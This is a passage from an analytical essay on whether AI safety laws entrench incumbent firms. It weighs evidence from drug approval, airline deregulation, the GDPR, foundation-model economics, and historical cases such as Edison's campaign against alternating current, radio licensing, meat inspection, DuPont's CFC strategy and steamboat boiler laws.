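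That conclusion depends heavily on Peltzman's model, which he fitted to only 15 yearly observations. New drug introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. The model accounts for this drop and predicts a recovery, but someone who didn't trust it might think the decline would have continued anyway. A comparison with Britain gives his conclusion some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

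Peltzman estimated that the amendments hurt consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines would have. His estimate doesn't include benefits from safer drugs. It also doesn't show which companies lost, because he counted medicines, not the firms that made them.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, separated firms by how much they spent on research. He used trends in British research productivity to estimate how American companies would have performed without FDA regulation. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and the sales they gained from weaker competition apparently more than made up for the decline.

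Britain is an imperfect comparison for both studies. As Peltzman pointed out, most new British drugs came from companies that also sold a lot in the United States, so American rules affected them too. Even so, Thomas's finding that a rule costly for everyone left the biggest firms better off is close to what critics of AI safety laws predict.

The biggest drug companies seem to have profited from amendments whose sponsors meant to restrain them. That isn't evidence that the companies captured the law. The amendments grew out of Senate hearings hostile to the industry, where a former medical director of one company testified that the industry sold too many of its failures. A regulator can also favour large companies without intending to. It may trust a company more after reviewing several of its drugs, and a large company can afford to wait for an answer.

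Governments can reduce these costs and still require approval. In 2017 the United States renewed and revised the programme under which makers of generic drugs (copies of medicines whose patents have expired) pay fees towards the FDA's reviews. The FDA still had to approve each drug. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the lower regulatory barriers associated with the revision were followed by significantly more entry and lower prices, though other things may have changed at the same time.

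### Permission to compete and permission to fly

Drug approval combines a safety test with control over who may sell. American aviation used a separate system for each, and the government abolished only one.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of closed entry, decided from 1938 to 1978 which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It never admitted a new trunk airline (a major long-distance carrier). The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls. By then a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for safety, and it continued to certify aircraft, pilots and airlines. New airlines soon appeared despite the certification requirements, including People Express, which began flying in 1981.

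Southwest Airlines had already shown before deregulation that a new airline could afford to comply with the safety rules. It started in 1971 with flights entirely within Texas, which didn't need the board's permission, but it still had to meet federal safety standards. Getting the board's permission was a much bigger obstacle for new airlines.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 freed fares and routes as well as entry, so the effect of freeing entry alone is hard to isolate. Safety certification may also have discouraged some people from starting airlines. But the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall over the following decades, which makes it hard to argue that passengers needed the Civil Aeronautics Board's restrictions for their safety.

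Free entry didn't produce a permanently competitive market either. Many of the new airlines failed or merged, and four companies eventually carried most domestic passengers. Today's market could be mistaken for one where the government still keeps new airlines out.

### How websites chose suppliers under the GDPR

A rule can also favour large firms by changing what their customers want. In May 2018 the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts what organisations may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Most websites share data about their visitors with outside suppliers that provide advertising, host videos or measure traffic. Under the GDPR, a careless supplier could get a website into legal trouble.

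*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018, by repeatedly visiting each site through a connection that appeared to be in France. After the GDPR took effect, websites dropped many suppliers but were more likely to keep the biggest, so the market became more concentrated.

| Change from before the GDPR | After one week | At the end of 2018 |
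|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25% | +6% |

Google and Facebook gained the most. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, so the websites' own choices probably caused the change. The sites that cut the most suppliers had only a few European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European readers risked a large fine for little gain.

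The study's main weakness is that it has no clean comparison group, because the GDPR covers any website that targets Europeans, wherever its owner is. Websites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade, so without the GDPR they might have used even more by the end of 2018. The one-week figures are more reliable, because three quarters of the drop happened within two days of the deadline. The study measured market shares, not prices, so it can't show whether the big suppliers began to charge more.

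It isn't clear why most of the effect disappeared. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have realised they could safely go back to their old suppliers. The increase in concentration lasted longest in advertising, which regulators had scrutinised the most. With stricter enforcement, Google and Facebook might have kept more of what they gained.

An AI law could have a similar effect even if it exempted startups. If a hospital were liable when its AI supplier broke a safety rule, it might well choose a familiar supplier that could pay compensation. The exemption would save a startup the cost of compliance, but it wouldn't reassure the hospital.

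### Regulation in general

These cases could be unusual. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) covers federal regulation of all kinds. Americans start fewer businesses than they used to, relative to the number that already exist, and growing regulation is an obvious possible cause.

They used a database that counts restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects. They compared 75 industries from 1999 to 2013 to see whether startups declined more where regulation grew faster, allowing for lasting differences between industries and for events that affected all of them in a particular year. They found no significant link between regulation and startups, even with a delay of up to two years. Startups had declined in lightly regulated industries too.

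They also found that more regulation was associated with slightly more job creation at firms with at least 500 employees, and with no clear change at firms with fewer than ten. The small-firm estimate is too imprecise to rule out a big gain or a big loss, so the difference may not reflect an advantage for large firms.

The estimate for startups is imprecise as well. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling an industry's regulation runs from a fall of about one percentage point in its startup rate to a rise of nearly two, compared with an average rate of 10.6%. Goldschlag and Tabarrok also counted new workplaces rather than new firms, so a new branch of a large chain counts as a startup in their data, although the numbers of new workplaces and new firms usually rise and fall together.

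An average over all regulations could also hide effects that cancel out. Goldschlag and Tabarrok suggest that health rules for restaurants might help new ones, because customers are more willing to try a place they know inspectors have checked. A trusted safety certificate might do the same for an unknown AI startup. In the 1980s, the economist Peter Pashigian pointed out that large plants may comply with environmental rules more efficiently, while small ones may benefit because inspectors watch them less closely. Lax inspection of small AI developers would also help them compete, but it would make the rule less useful for safety.

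Bailey and Thomas (2017) used data very similar to Goldschlag and Tabarrok's but reached a different conclusion. They found that 10% more regulation was associated with 0.5% fewer new firms and 0.9% less hiring, and that the link was stronger for small firms. In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020) reran both analyses and traced the disagreement to how each pair measured new business. Bailey and Thomas measured percentage changes in the number of new firms, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok measured the startup rate in percentage points.

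The choice matters because industries differ. If new regulations lower the startup rate by two percentage points, an industry that started at 4% loses half of its new firms, while one that started at 10% loses only a fifth. When Chambers and colleagues let the effect of regulation vary between industries and over time, they did find that more regulation was associated with a lower startup rate.

So the finding of no effect depends on an assumption that may be wrong. But Bailey and Thomas found only a small effect. On their figures, doubling an industry's regulation would go with roughly 3.5% fewer new firms. These results are a good reason to doubt that regulation always does small firms serious harm. All of them are correlations, though, and they cover every kind of federal regulation, so they are a poor guide to the effects of any particular safety law.

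### An AI market that concentrates without safety rules

If a few firms dominate AI after a safety law passes, the law may not be the cause. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each spend $1 billion on training, $5 million on complying with a safety law and $20 on serving each customer. The law would add only 0.5% to each firm's fixed costs, so almost all of the larger firm's advantage in cost per customer would come from training.

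| Cost per customer | Firm with 10 million customers | Firm with 100 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $100.00 | $10.00 |
| Serving | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Compliance | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Total | $120.50 | $30.05 |

Compliance accounts for only 45 cents of the larger firm's $90.45 advantage per customer. A law would matter much more if it cost hundreds of millions of dollars, delayed a release by a year or stopped the smaller firm from selling at all.

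Vipra and Korinek describe other advantages unrelated to safety rules. A company that builds one model can build related ones more cheaply. Chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce, and the earliest firms already have many of them. Large technology companies had also invested in AI developers, as Microsoft had in OpenAI and Alphabet in Anthropic. Vipra and Korinek expected much more competition among models behind the frontier, including open-source ones.

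They were answering a Google engineer's memo, leaked in May 2023, which claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant protection from competitors. Events since then support parts of both views. No single firm has taken over the frontier, and by Mozilla's estimate the best open-weight models are only months behind. But the leaders have become enormous. Kahn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. He also relays a Financial Times report that the British government was assessing how losing access to the leading models would damage Britain's economy and security, which suggests that officials didn't think they could easily replace them.

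Much of this happened while the leading firms faced few rules written for them. Kahn repeats a favourite joke of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that OpenAI and Anthropic are less regulated than a San Francisco sandwich shop. Kahn adds that California's law has made this less true, though it is still true of federal law.

To measure entrenchment, an economist would have to compare the AI market with what it would have been without the safety law, which will be difficult. Thomas could at least compare American drug companies with British ones, but the leading AI firms sell the same models in many countries, and a law in one large market may change what they do everywhere, as the GDPR did for websites.

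Concentration can also come first and make capture more likely. Vipra and Korinek warned that regulatory capture could grow if a few producers came to dominate. They still thought the leading developers might need regulation like that of public utilities, including safety standards, because competition puts less pressure on careless firms when customers have few alternatives. They also noted that a concentrated industry might invest more in safety, because competition can push firms to release products too quickly.

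There is little evidence so far of what AI safety laws cost firms. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect a year later. The thresholds in such laws limit how large the cost can be relative to a firm's budget. For example, the spending threshold for the heavier duties in July's version of the FRONTIER Act works out at about $333 million a year. Compliance would have to cost a company at that threshold about $33 million a year to reach a tenth of its development budget. Yearly audits could conceivably cost that much, but it would be surprising.

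### Which rules are likely to entrench firms

Regulation seems most likely to entrench incumbents when officials can reject a competitor that meets the safety standard. The Civil Aeronautics Board had this power, and removing that power let new airlines enter the market. An AI licence would carry the same risk if officials could refuse it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a dislike of foreign or open-weight competitors.

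A rule can also entrench large firms if each new product needs expensive tests before it earns anything and nobody knows how long approval will take. American drug approval had both features after 1962. SB 53 is very different, since it mainly requires disclosure. Requiring government approval for every powerful model would be closer to drug approval, although the firms that can afford to train such models are richer than small drug companies were.

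Customers' legal risks matter too, as the GDPR showed, and exempting small suppliers doesn't remove them. A government could help by letting independent bodies certify small developers' models, so that a hospital wouldn't have to rely on a developer's reputation, and by paying for some of the tests.

The number of rules in an industry is a much weaker guide to whether they protect incumbents. Many duties that cost little to meet may protect them less than one rule that lets an agency postpone a decision indefinitely. Lawmakers could set a deadline for that decision, but if the agency had to approve any model it hadn't finished testing by then, a dangerous one could get through.

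## When established interests invoked safety: electricity, radio, meat and CFCs

Drug companies hadn't asked for the 1962 rules that helped the largest of them, and Google hadn't asked for the rules that helped it in 2018. The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI is different because these companies both warn of a danger and propose the remedy. Established interests have done this before, and for some American cases we have their letters or their managers' recollections. For each case, it helps to ask whether the hazard was real, who raised it, who would gain from the proposed rule, and what happened.

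### Edison against alternating current

Thomas Edison's company began supplying electricity in New York in 1882. It used direct current, which flows one way, at 110 volts. This low voltage was fairly safe, but it required thick copper wires, and each power station could serve only customers within about a mile.

In 1886 George Westinghouse's company began selling alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again at the customer's building, so one station could supply a much larger area through thinner wires. By the end of 1887, barely a year after opening its first commercial power station, Westinghouse had 68 to Edison's 121.

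In February 1888 Edison's company published a pamphlet accusing its competitors of infringing its patents and selling a dangerous product. That spring, high-voltage lighting wires in New York killed three people, including a 15-year-old boy, within weeks. The city let companies string tangles of badly insulated wires overhead, and about a third of the wires belonged to companies that no longer existed.

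In June Harold Brown, an electrical engineer with no obvious connection to Edison, asked the city's Board of Electrical Control to limit alternating current to 300 volts. This would have ruined Westinghouse's system. For the same power, distance and percentage of energy lost, the copper a line needs is inversely proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 1,000 volts to 300 would have required (1,000 ÷ 300)², or about 11, times as much copper. Edison's system already ran well below the limit.

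Edison lent Brown his laboratory and an assistant, Arthur Kennelly. Brown then killed dogs with alternating current in front of invited audiences, after showing that one of them could survive direct current at up to 1,000 volts. The day after his second demonstration, Brown wrote that the legislature was certain to pass a 300-volt limit that autumn (*Letter from Harold P Brown to Arthur Edwin Kennelly, August 4th, 1888*).

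Edison's company hid much of its support for Brown. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) describes 45 letters that the New York Sun published in August 1889. Brown said someone had stolen papers from his desk and offered a $500 reward, which Hughes treats as evidence that the letters were genuine. In one of them, Hastings, the company's secretary and treasurer, asked Brown to send a pamphlet to a list of Missouri officials (*Letter from Edison Electric Light Co, Frank Seymour Hastings*). In another, Brown asked Edison for a testimonial to help him get a 300-volt limit in Scranton, Pennsylvania, and Edison sent one. Brown also wanted $5,000 towards buying Westinghouse generators for New York's new electric chair and for a public test of their efficiency. He told Edison this would help him shut off overhead alternating current in the state and "head off investors".

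Edison probably believed in the danger all the same. He predicted in a private letter in November 1886 that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. He also protested when his own company bought patents for an alternating-current system.

In October 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died on the wires above a horrified crowd in Manhattan. The next month Edison wrote in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* that high-voltage currents had caused nearly a hundred deaths. He wanted to prohibit alternating current and limit direct current to 600 or 700 volts, much as cities had made steam boilers safe by limiting their pressure. He opposed the popular remedy of burying the wires because he thought no insulation would last and the deaths would move into manholes and houses.

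Edison's opponents weren't reliable on safety either. Hughes records that the National Electric Light Association, a trade body, unanimously resolved that neither alternating nor direct current was dangerous. When the lighting companies told New York's mayor that their wires were safe, he replied, "we get news of all who touch them through the coroners office".

Alternating current is more dangerous than direct current at the same voltage, so Brown was partly right. But he blamed it for 30 deaths, and Westinghouse's investigators, who were not neutral, found only one that it might have caused. Much of the danger came from running any high-voltage current through badly insulated wires above crowded streets.

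Brown never got his limit in New York, and similar bills in Ohio and Virginia came close but failed. In Virginia, according to Hughes, opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen cities and towns with electricity were Edison's customers. After the courts allowed it in December 1889, New York instead cut down its overhead lines and moved them underground, as Chicago and most European cities already required. Engineers also improved the equipment. Elihu Thomson, whose company competed with both Edison and Westinghouse, had advised against alternating current until he found a device to protect the transformer, and his company began selling alternating current only after that. Alternating current could still kill, and in 1895 Franklin Pope, an engineer who had written a well-known defence of it, died in an accident with it.

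Edison's company began developing alternating-current equipment in 1890. Two years later it merged with Thomson's to form General Electric, which controlled three quarters of the American electrical business. The merger gave Edison's company much of the market power it hadn't got from a safety law. By Carpenter and Moss's proposed standard for proving capture, the letters are good evidence of intent and action, but policy never shifted, so the attempt at capture failed.

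### Radio and the right to transmit

Two radio stations that use the same wavelength in the same area can make each other unintelligible. At sea, this can drown out a distress call. By 1910 the US Navy was complaining that amateurs, many of them teenage boys, interrupted its messages and occasionally sent fake ones.

When the Titanic sank in April 1912, newspapers printed a false report that the ship was under tow and everyone was safe. Many people blamed amateur wireless operators for the report, though it may have come from two unrelated messages that somebody had run together. Amateurs didn't cause the deaths. A more important failure was that the only wireless operator on the Californian, a ship close enough for its crew to see the Titanic's rockets, had gone to bed.

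Congress dealt with that failure by requiring many passenger ships to keep an operator on duty at all hours. In August it also passed the Radio Act of 1912, which confined most amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres or less. Engineers thought these were nearly useless over long distances. The Navy and commercial companies such as Marconi got the better wavelengths. The sinking of the Titanic helped the law pass, but bills to control amateurs had already been before Congress for two years.

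The engineers were wrong about short waves. In 1923 amateurs used them to hold a conversation across the Atlantic, and governments and companies soon wanted those wavelengths too. The discovery was a lucky result of a rule meant to get amateurs out of the way.

By then people were buying radios to listen to music and news. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, assigned wavelengths to broadcasters until a court ruled in April 1926 that he had no power to make a station stay on its assigned wavelength. The attorney general's office agreed, and Hoover stopped trying. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next few months, and others changed wavelength or raised their power. In many places listeners heard two or three stations at once.

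The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission to decide who could broadcast, according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1928 the commission reorganised the whole band and set aside 40 channels for powerful stations with little or no competition on their wavelength at night. This had a technical reason, since radio waves travel much further after dark and many farmers had no local station. But most of these channels went to large commercial stations, many affiliated with the new national networks. The commission made many smaller stations share a channel or broadcast at low power, and a lot of university stations closed.

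The economist Thomas Hazlett thinks the government didn't need to choose the broadcasters. Stations had been claiming wavelengths on a first-come, first-served basis, and in November 1926 an Illinois court protected the Chicago Tribune's station from a newcomer on a nearby wavelength. Rulings like this could have grown into a system of property rights in which owners could sell wavelengths as they could land. In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, Hazlett (1990) argues that Congress knowingly rejected that system. In his view, licensing was an implicit deal that protected established broadcasters from new competitors and gave politicians influence over broadcasting.

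Ronald Coase, who in 1959 had proposed selling wavelengths, thought instead that policymakers had made a mistake. They assumed that the government must allocate wavelengths because wavelengths are scarce, but people buy and sell land, which is also scarce. Hazlett (2014) replies that Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 law in 1934, after seeing its effects for seven years. That is a good reason to doubt that the law was simply a mistake, but it doesn't show whom Congress wanted to help, because legislators who sincerely thought the law was working would also have re-enacted it.

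Others think Congress was trying to serve the public. In 1926 Representative Luther Johnson of Texas warned that station owners could have American politics largely at their mercy, and someone with that fear might well be unwilling to give them permanent property rights. But the 1928 allocation strengthened large commercial stations, and in 1934 the Senate rejected a proposal to reserve a quarter of the channels for non-profit stations. Congress may have started with a genuine worry about concentrated power and then accepted a system that increased it.

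Most of the evidence on who pushed for the law comes from its critics. The libertarian magazine Reason (2024) says that the National Association of Broadcasters led the lobbying for a commission. A review from the Hoover Institution suggests that Herbert Hoover let the voluntary system fail so that Congress would act, and quotes his memoirs, in which he complained that the system's "very success" had made legislation harder to get. But he had little choice, because a court and the attorney general's office had both told him that he lacked the authority to enforce the system.

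Preventing interference required some rules about power and wavelength, but it didn't require officials to judge which applicant deserved to broadcast. According to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*, officials kept doing this through hearings until 1981, and Reason blames the same system for delaying FM radio and mobile phones for decades. The power to choose among technically acceptable applicants is much like the power that kept new airlines out of the American market.

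### Meat inspection in 1891 and 1906

Small firms can use safety arguments against large ones too. In the 1880s a few Chicago companies, including Swift and Armour, began slaughtering cattle on a huge scale and sending the beef across the country in refrigerated railway cars. Local slaughterhouses couldn't match their prices, and told the public that Chicago beef might come from diseased animals. In 1889 Minnesota banned the sale of fresh meat unless an inspector in the state had examined the animal within 24 hours before its slaughter, which excluded beef from Chicago however healthy the cattle were. The Supreme Court struck the law down the following year.

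Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, argues that the federal Meat Inspection Act of 1891 had similar origins. He links it closely to the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, and thinks both partly reflected the fears of local slaughterhouses that were losing business and of farmers who had to sell their cattle to a few powerful buyers. The *Meat packing* article on Mises Wiki, whose publisher opposes such regulation, quotes him as finding no evidence of a major health problem from eating beef at the time.

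The big packers had reasons to accept federal inspection. Several European countries had banned American pork because of parasites, and an official certificate might reopen those markets. It would also counter the rumours at home. Competitors had wanted the rule to restrain the big packers, but it could give the packers free advertising because the government paid the inspectors.

The evidence of a hazard was much better in the meat industry by 1906. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat plants, and two investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed many of them. Sales fell, especially abroad. The packers told Congress that they supported inspection, but they fought the terms of the bill. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted them to pay a fee for each animal and print the date on canned meat. Roosevelt worried that inspectors would be vulnerable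 to the packers' friends in Congress if they relied on it for money. The packers defeated both the fee and the dates, and Congress funded inspection with a permanent $3 million a year from taxes.

The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 improved on the earlier system. Inspectors examined animals before and after slaughter, could condemn unfit meat, and enforced cleanliness standards in plants that sold across state lines. This gave consumers some protection from visible disease, dirt and false labels, but much less from bacteria, which an inspector can't see or smell. In 1993 hamburgers contaminated with E. coli killed four children in the western United States, although the meat had passed federal inspection, and regular testing for bacteria began only after that.

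The effect on small firms is harder to establish. Newman, a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, argues that large packers received larger inspection subsidies and that the cost of complying drove smaller competitors out. Large packers needed more inspections because they slaughtered more animals, so they didn't necessarily receive more help per animal. The claim about compliance costs is plausible because rebuilding a dirty plant costs a small firm more for each animal it sells. But retail butchers were exempt, and until 1967 so were plants that sold only within their own state. Many of the smallest businesses therefore avoided the cost, and their customers didn't get the protection.

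Any advantage that large packers may have gained didn't last. By the late twentieth century, most of the firms that dominated the industry in 1906 had failed or been taken over, as competitors built plants closer to the cattle. Public funding of inspection wasn't obviously wrong either. It spared small interstate packers a fee, but taxpayers bore a cost that packers would otherwise have paid or passed on.

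### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone there. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so its loss would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

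DuPont owned over half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, write that the company paid for research but campaigned for delay. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but warned that the chemicals supported 200,000 American jobs. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace campaign document, reports that a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman in 1975 as calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale".

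In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, and the government then banned most such uses. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that this left American CFC producers with too many factories and little power to raise prices. European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. When official estimates of ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, which were too expensive to compete with CFCs.

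In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's scientists looked at the growth in CFC production and concluded that it would significantly deplete the ozone layer. Company officials also expected strict American rules if DuPont did nothing. In September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont came out in favour of international limits.

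By then DuPont had a commercial reason to support restrictions on CFCs. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so it could sell 80 to 90% less by volume and take in the same money. The substitutes also cost more to make, but few companies had the skill to make them, so DuPont expected better profit margins. Customers wouldn't resist much, because the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But they would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont wanted the restrictions to cover its European rivals too, who suspected it had already made a technical breakthrough.

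Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, rules out new management as the explanation because Du Pont's leadership was consistent through the first three phases of its strategy. Smith also dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, which counts against some people's suspicion that expiring patents were the reason.

American environmental officials proposed to phase out CFCs within ten years, but DuPont still wanted 20 to 30. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise that would halve production by about 2000. Soon afterwards, measurements from aircraft linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

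A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think nobody needed to, because the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. Their account relies partly on help from DuPont staff, who had some reason to make the company look far-sighted. But a flattering account would probably have credited science more and profit less.

The rule favoured large producers. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to help poorer countries pay for the change, but they rejected a proposal to make companies license the new technology. Maxwell and Briscoe count small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers because they couldn't easily make the substitutes.

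DuPont didn't get everything it had hoped for. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and limited some ozone-damaging substitutes over DuPont's objections. Other substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down.

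The treaty worked. Countries have ended nearly all production of the chemicals it controls. In January 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was on course to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

A company can support a justified rule for selfish reasons. DuPont's support probably helped, because it undermined the argument that industry couldn't do without CFCs. But its motive showed in the terms it asked for, such as a longer transition and freedom to sell damaging substitutes. Governments did better when they accepted the company's support and rejected some of those terms.

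### How far four cases can take the argument

The DuPont case shows that a rule isn't necessarily bad just because its sponsor will profit from it. Edison sincerely believed in a hazard that was real, but the remedy he proposed wasn't a good one, so a real hazard and a sincere sponsor aren't enough to justify a remedy.

These four cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often firms misuse safety arguments. They are well known partly because they are dramatic. Someone stole Brown's letters and a newspaper printed them, but most lobbying leaves no such record, and historians rarely write about companies that quietly support sensible rules. Another writer could choose four cases that all make incumbents look honest, or four that all make them look cynical.

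To estimate how often this happens, a researcher would need a list of all the safety rules that established firms proposed in some period, including those that failed, and would have to ask the same questions about each. Even then, the answers might not be simple, because in two of these four cases the people who raised the hazard changed from one law to the next.

| Case | Was the hazard real? | Who raised it? | Who would gain from the rule? | What happened? |
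|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, mainly from high voltage in badly insulated overhead wires | Newspapers, Brown and Edison | Edison's company | Voltage limits failed; New York buried its wires; alternating current won |
| Radio | Yes, though amateurs didn't cause the Titanic deaths | The Navy in 1912; broadcasters and listeners in the 1920s | The Navy and Marconi, then large stations | Rules reduced interference, but officials chose who could broadcast for decades |
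| Meat | Little evidence for beef in 1891; filthy plants in 1906 | Local slaughterhouses and farmers, then Sinclair and federal investigators | Local competitors hoped to; large packers gained free certification | Taxpayers funded inspection; consumers got partial protection; the effect on small firms is disputed |
| CFCs | Yes | Scientists and environmental groups, with DuPont joining late | DuPont and other large producers of substitutes | Countries phased CFCs out, and the ozone layer is recovering |

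## When use spread before the rules: steamboats and cars

Americans came to depend on steamboats, and later cars, before any federal safety law covered them. If use alone makes a technology safe, the death rates for both should show it.

### Exploding boilers

The steamboats on the Mississippi and other western rivers had crude high-pressure engines, typically with a row of up to seven boilers. Most boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during a stop so they wouldn't have to build up steam again. But the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal, and the weakened boiler could burst.

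Engineers knew from experience that low water in a boiler was dangerous, but they didn't know why. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the House of Representatives told the treasury secretary to investigate. He gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research.

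From 1831 to 1836 the institute's team ran experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry outside the city. The team proved that hydrogen wasn't the cause and that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. They also showed that injecting water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, although many people believed it raised it.

Few people on the rivers learned of the institute's findings. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts that the institute printed 500 copies of its report and that some steamboat engineers had trained for only three months. The findings reached a wide audience in 1849, when the federal patent commissioner included long extracts in his own report and printed 10,000 copies.

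### A weak law and a strong one

Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they applied only to travel within each state. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed the first federal safety law that summer.

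The steamboat law was weak. Boat owners had to pay for an inspection twice a year, but the law didn't set any standard for it. The inspector's only income was the owner's $5 fee, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few people sued, partly because many owners couldn't have paid damages.

The 1852 law created a federal inspection service. Its inspectors tested each passenger boat's boilers every year by filling them with water at one and a half times their working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat had to have a safety valve in a locked case so the crew couldn't tamper with it.

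The table shows deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers, calculated from Langlois and colleagues' yearly estimates. The figures include passengers and crew but not deaths from fires, sinkings or other accidents.

| Period | Deaths | Person-miles travelled (billions) | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1829–36 | About 450 | 2.1 | 22 |
| 1837–44 | 777 | 6.0 | 13 |
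| 1845–52 | 1,191 | 12.0 | 9.9 |
| 1853–60 | 578 | 20.8 | 2.8 |

Before the 1852 law, steamboat boilers became safer per mile but killed more people in each period, because travel grew faster than the risk fell. Total deaths dropped only after the law.

The historian John Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) treated the laws as a victory over a failed free market. In his account, public outrage and the efforts of scientifically trained people slowly overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. Langlois and colleagues reply that the market wasn't failing as badly as Burke thought, since the risk per mile had been falling for decades. They credit many small improvements in equipment, and suggest that owners may also have supervised crews better as boats with five or more owners became less common.

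They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law but a large one from the 1852 law, which they estimated by projecting the earlier trend in the explosion rate forward. Multiplying the projected rates by the amount of travel gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but only 47 happened. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860, so part of the law's effect may have been to speed up improvements that were coming anyway.

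New equipment may also explain some of the improvement. Shortly before 1852, many owners installed a "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boilers while the boat was docked. But the timing fits the law better. Langlois and colleagues found no significant change when they tested 1848 and 1850 as the turning point, and 1854 and 1856 fitted less well than 1852.

They suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its rules. Their own figures only weakly support this, because the explosion rate didn't clearly fall after the 1849 report, then dropped by almost three quarters between 1852 and 1853. The rules and the research also weren't really alternatives, since an inspector is more useful if he knows what makes a boiler burst.

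The 1852 law benefited the boat owners too. Western owners had wanted the government to pay for inspections, and Congress agreed. Congress also dropped the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence, as the owners had urged. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this would be weak capture at worst, because passengers were much safer with the law than without it.

### Who belonged in the street

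Steamboat passengers had at least chosen to board, but many of the people cars killed in American cities were pedestrians, some of them children playing in the street.

In the early 1920s the law mostly favoured pedestrians. The historian Peter Norton explains in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, an article adapted from his 2008 book *Fighting Traffic*, that by custom everyone had a right to use the street. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down the city of Joliet's requirement that pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles. Juries almost always sided with the pedestrian. In 1923 a New York judge said that driving was a privilege, which the state could limit or withdraw.

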